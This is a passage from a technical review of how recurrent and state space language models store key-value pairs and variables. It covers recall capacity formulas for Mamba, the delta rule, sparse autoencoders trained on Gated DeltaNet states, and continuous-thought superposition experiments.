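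x = √(ND / (n + N))

The largest of V random noise readings is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero, so the probability of choosing the right token is roughly

p = Φ(x − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Koren and colleagues derive this formula for a simplified one-layer Mamba. They also show that no recall mechanism of this kind can do fundamentally better, since ND has to grow in proportion to n log V. The table applies the formula to N = D = 128 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

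| Stored pairs | Length of crosstalk relative to the wanted value | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.53 | 94% |
| 500 | 1.97 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 2.79 | 20% |

With 300 pairs, there are more keys than key dimensions, and the crosstalk vector is longer than the value vector. Recall still mostly works because the model only has to pick the best match. Recall works for the same reason in the random-code networks of Frady and colleagues, whose signal ratio has N in place of ND.

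### Overwriting an old value

Linear attention only adds. If a text first gives the key k₁ the value 3 and later changes it to 4, reading with k₁ returns 7. The delta rule avoids this by first checking what is already stored under the key, and then adding only the difference:

S(t) = S(t−1) + β (v − S(t−1) k) kᵀ

The number β sets the strength of the write. If β = 1 and k has length one, reading with k afterwards returns exactly v. The table compares the two rules on the keys from the previous example.

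| Write | Plain sum, read with k₁ | Plain sum, read with k₂ | Delta rule, read with k₁ | Delta rule, read with k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 under k₁ | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 under k₂ | 6 | 6.8 | 4.92 | 5 |
| 4 under k₁ | 10 | 9.2 | 4 | 4.45 |

The correct final values are 4 and 5. The delta rule stores the newest value correctly but introduces an error in the other because the keys overlap. Its errors are much smaller than those of the plain sum.

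Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate α. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives its update, which in the notation used here is

S(t) = α S(t−1) (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

The gate α is one number that shrinks the whole matrix equally in every direction. The term in brackets erases only what is stored along k, which can point in any direction. The delta rule can therefore erase one of two values that share the same neurons, which an LSTM's forget gates can't do. This removes one of the main reasons for a gated network to give each variable its own neuron.

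### Finding the stored pairs in a small Mamba

Koren and colleagues tested whether trained models store variables this way. In their task, the model reads a list of key-value pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7. Later the keys reappear in a different order among random tokens, and the model must output each key's value.

The proposed mechanism begins with Mamba's short convolution, which combines each token with the ones just before it. When the model reads 6, the convolution also supplies the preceding A, so the model can write the value 6 under the key A. When A appears again, it serves as the query. If every token has its own dimension, recall is perfect. In a smaller state, the vectors must overlap, which causes some crosstalk.

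To look for this mechanism, Koren and colleagues trained a linear version of a one-layer Mamba. A linear network's internal coordinates are arbitrary, so they compared only those products of weight matrices that stay the same when the coordinates are rotated. One product determines which stored key a query matches, and another determines which stored value reaches the output. Both had almost exactly the predicted layout, but their nonzero blocks were more complicated than predicted. The researchers attribute this extra complexity to the model learning to store real pairs and ignore other neighbouring tokens.

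This is good evidence because, in the linear model, those two products determine the output for every possible input. The researchers also show a readable picture of a single state, which is weaker evidence. The raw state looks random, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary gives a table with marks at the pairs the model has read.

The Mamba state and the recovered table resemble the repeat-copy states of Karuvally and colleagues before and after their change of basis. But the repeat-copy network had a dimension for every value, while the recovered table has far more cells than the Mamba state has numbers. The projection can therefore only approximate the table, and it works because almost all the cells are empty.

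Removing the convolution made recall fail completely, while a model with only the convolution and the state space layer had nearly perfect recall. Recall accuracy also followed the formula across many combinations of N and D, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. The researchers used the best of several random seeds for each combination, so the results show what these models can store but not how reliably they learn to do so. The full nonlinear Mamba fitted the same curve only after the researchers roughly halved one constant to match the data.

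The experiments on pretrained Mamba-2 language models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters measured only recall accuracy. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most. This agrees with the theory, but almost any memory of limited size would behave this way. The circuit itself has been seen only in small models trained on the lookup task.

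### How much text a fixed state can copy

In 2024, when Mamba was new, Jelassi and colleagues compared how well transformers and state space models copy text. A model with a fixed-size state can't copy every text once the texts are long enough, because the state has too few possible values. A state of M numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(Mb) values, while there are V^L possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V. If L log₂ V is larger than Mb, at least two texts produce the same state, and no later computation can copy both correctly.

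A state of 128 × 128 numbers at 16 bits each can store at most about 16,800 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a model with many such states has a correspondingly higher limit. But the formula for recall predicts that accuracy for one such state falls to 68% at only 500 pairs. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong tokens, the recalled information comes to about 0.3 bits per number in the state, close to the maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per neuron that Frady and colleagues found for random codes.

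The delta rule can use the space better, but it doesn't change the counting limit. Real text is also more predictable than random tokens, so a model can store it in fewer bits. Hybrid models avoid the limit by combining recurrent layers with some ordinary attention layers, whose memory grows with the length of the text. Good copying by a hybrid model is therefore weak evidence of what its recurrent state can hold.

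### Taking apart the state of a language model

Most interpretability work on language models examines the vectors that layers pass to each other. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, describe each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Young notes that earlier work of this kind on Mamba and RWKV also analysed layer outputs. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) likewise works with activations, steering selected subspaces to improve Mamba's performance.

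A recurrent layer's output can omit most of what its state stores. The output is S q, so it depends on the current query q. A value whose key is perpendicular to that query has no effect on the output, even though a later query might retrieve it perfectly.

Young's *WriteSAE* therefore trains its dictionary on the state itself. Each entry, or atom, is a matrix of the form v kᵀ, the same form as the matrix Gated DeltaNet writes for each token. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid language model, and 5,000 passages of web text. In the part of the model Young studied most closely, 316 of the 2,048 atoms remained in use.

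The main test replaces one write in the state with the best-matching atom and lets the model continue. It then measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the edit, which is zero if they are identical. As controls, Young deleted the write or replaced it with a random atom.

| Layer | Learned atom (median) | Write deleted (median) | Random atom (median) | Atom better than deletion |
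|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Replacing a write with a learned atom nearly always causes less disturbance than deleting it. In layers 1 and 17, however, the median disturbance is still over 70% of what deletion causes, so the atom is not a close substitute for the write. The sizes of the disturbances are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms, around a thousandth of the pooled figure for layer 9.

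The random control matters because Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Young's random atoms did worse than deletion, so the learned directions contain information about the writes. But an ordinary autoencoder, whose atoms Young converted to the right shape after training, did just as well on the main part of Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 91.4% compared with 91.3%.

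The results are less consistent in other models. Atoms beat deletion 88% of the time in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, but only 45% in RWKV-7 and 48% in a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The autoencoder reconstructed the larger Qwen model's state more accurately than the smaller one's, so accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee useful atoms. When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared.

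Young also edited the state to steer what the model writes. For target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the edit added a chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. The target word then appeared in all 300 test continuations, up from a third of them. Across all four groups of target words, the rate rose only from 8.3% to 25% of 1,200 trials. This one group accounts for both figures, so no target word from the other three groups appeared, with or without the edit.

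None of this identifies a variable, because an atom combines a key with a particular value. It describes something the model might store, rather than a place that could hold different values. Variables should be easier to find here than in an Elman network, because the model computes its keys explicitly and S k returns whatever is stored under k. One could replace the value under one key, leave the others unchanged, and check whether later text changes to match, as Grant and colleagues did with counts.

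It is also unclear how full these states are. *SPARE* (2026), a method for compressing the states of linear attention, starts from the observation that they are low-rank to varying degrees, so a few directions account for most of each matrix. Small components can still matter when a query reads them, so low rank doesn't necessarily mean that a state has spare room. *SPARE* also finds limits to compressing the state by dropping individual coordinates, as we would expect if the stored values are spread over many coordinates.

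### Shift matrices and self-attention

One way Karuvally and colleagues connect their travelling waves to large models is through H3, an earlier state space model that starts training with a shift matrix as its recurrent matrix. Its state therefore begins as a shift register like the one White and colleagues analysed. Karuvally and colleagues report that this starting point has greatly improved the performance of such models.

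H3's shift resembles the variable binding circuit, but it is built into the architecture, as it is in Keller and colleagues' networks. It therefore isn't evidence that training would discover hidden variable memories. Mamba's short convolution plays a similar role in the lookup task by making the previous token available when it is needed. The two kinds of storage can thus work together, with a short shift holding the most recent tokens and a matrix of keys and values holding older ones.

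The wave model also connects to transformers. If its rule f is self-attention, each new vector is a weighted sum of the stored ones, and the wave carries the results along. Karuvally and colleagues conclude that a transformer generating text is implicitly a travelling-wave memory, and suggest that this is why transformers are easier to train than recurrent networks.

The equations match for a single attention head, but the comparison explains little, because the wave model allows f to be any function. A transformer also keeps its records in place, and only their distance from the newest token changes. Each token has its own record, so the transformer doesn't have to add the records together in one vector. The paper's experiments cover only Elman networks, and the suggestion about training remains untested.

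### Several paths in one vector

A transformer can also become recurrent by feeding its last hidden vector back in as the next input, as in Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues. When a language model reasons step by step, it usually generates a token at each step and uses it as the next input. The vector that replaces the token in Coconut is called a continuous thought, and unlike a token, it can contain several possibilities at once.

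Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how this could help with a search problem. The model reads a list of one-way connections between nodes, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and must say which candidate is reachable. They prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this if the thought after c steps is

t(c) = (1/√m) Σ u(v)

where the sum covers the m nodes reachable within c steps, and u(v) is the vector for node v.

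Suppose r leads to a and b, a leads to c, and b leads to d. The first thought is (r + a + b)/√3, and the second is (r + a + b + c + d)/√5. The dot product of the second thought with c is 1/√5, or about 0.45, while its dot product with an unreachable node is 0. The model then compares the dot products for the two candidates to choose its final answer.

To compute the next thought, the first layer copies the two nodes of each connection into one place. The second layer attends to every connection that starts at a node in the current thought, and adds the nodes where those connections end. A further step changes to coordinates with one axis per token, applies a threshold that sets small values to zero and makes the rest equal, and changes back.

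This is superposition only in the sense of adding vectors. The proof assumes that the token vectors are perpendicular, so it needs at least as many dimensions as tokens. The threshold discards amounts, so a thought holds one bit per node, recording whether that node has been reached, and couldn't store an arbitrary number. The construction needs as many steps as there are edges in the graph's longest shortest path. The best known method with ordinary written steps needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes, but Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a faster one exists.

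In the experiments, a two-layer model trained from scratch with continuous thoughts solved nearly all the problems. The same model with written steps solved about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written steps solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. At the first step, the model's attention to connections from reachable nodes averaged 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other connections. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while attention to connections on the correct path averaged 2.23. The search therefore starts broad and narrows towards one path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why the model represents other paths without being trained to do so. In a simplified model, how strongly a thought favours particular connections stays bounded during training, so the model continues to represent several options.

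Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, asked whether the same thing happens in models pretrained on ordinary language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other models with Coconut, then retested the models without the continuous thoughts.

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
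| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly used their thoughts. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the strongest reading at the first thought and stayed so, which suggests that the model computed it in a single pass and then kept it. The models trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts, and their readings favoured the correct next node but still gave some weight to its neighbours.

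The drop to 13.8% probably overstates how much search information was lost. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so a model that scores well below that is no longer answering the question properly. A more specific test would be to remove one node from a thought and check whether the model loses only the paths through that node.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied Soft Thinking, which requires no training and feeds a model a weighted mixture of token vectors. In QwQ-32B, a large reasoning model, these mixtures had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the most likely token's vector, so they contained very little superposition. When they gave a smaller pretrained model, Pythia-1B, equal mixtures of several tokens, its predictions still settled on a few tokens in the last layers. This didn't happen when the model had random weights, and the effect grew during pretraining.

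These measurements translate hidden vectors into predicted tokens. That suits the researchers' question, which was whether a vector represents several next tokens at once, but the measurements could miss a variable stored along directions that don't affect the next token. Storing an input along such directions would let a recurrent network keep it for later without changing the current prediction.

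Width mattered more than depth in the models trained from scratch. With about 15 million parameters each, a 2-layer model with 768 dimensions reached 96% and a 12-layer model with 320 dimensions reached 72%. Models with 64 dimensions or fewer never exceeded 69%, however many layers they had. The construction of Zhu and colleagues needs more than 120 dimensions for this task, because it uses three blocks that each have room for all 40 tokens, plus some dimensions for position. That could explain why the narrowest models failed, but not why the 320-dimension model, which had enough room, gained only about two points from its thoughts.
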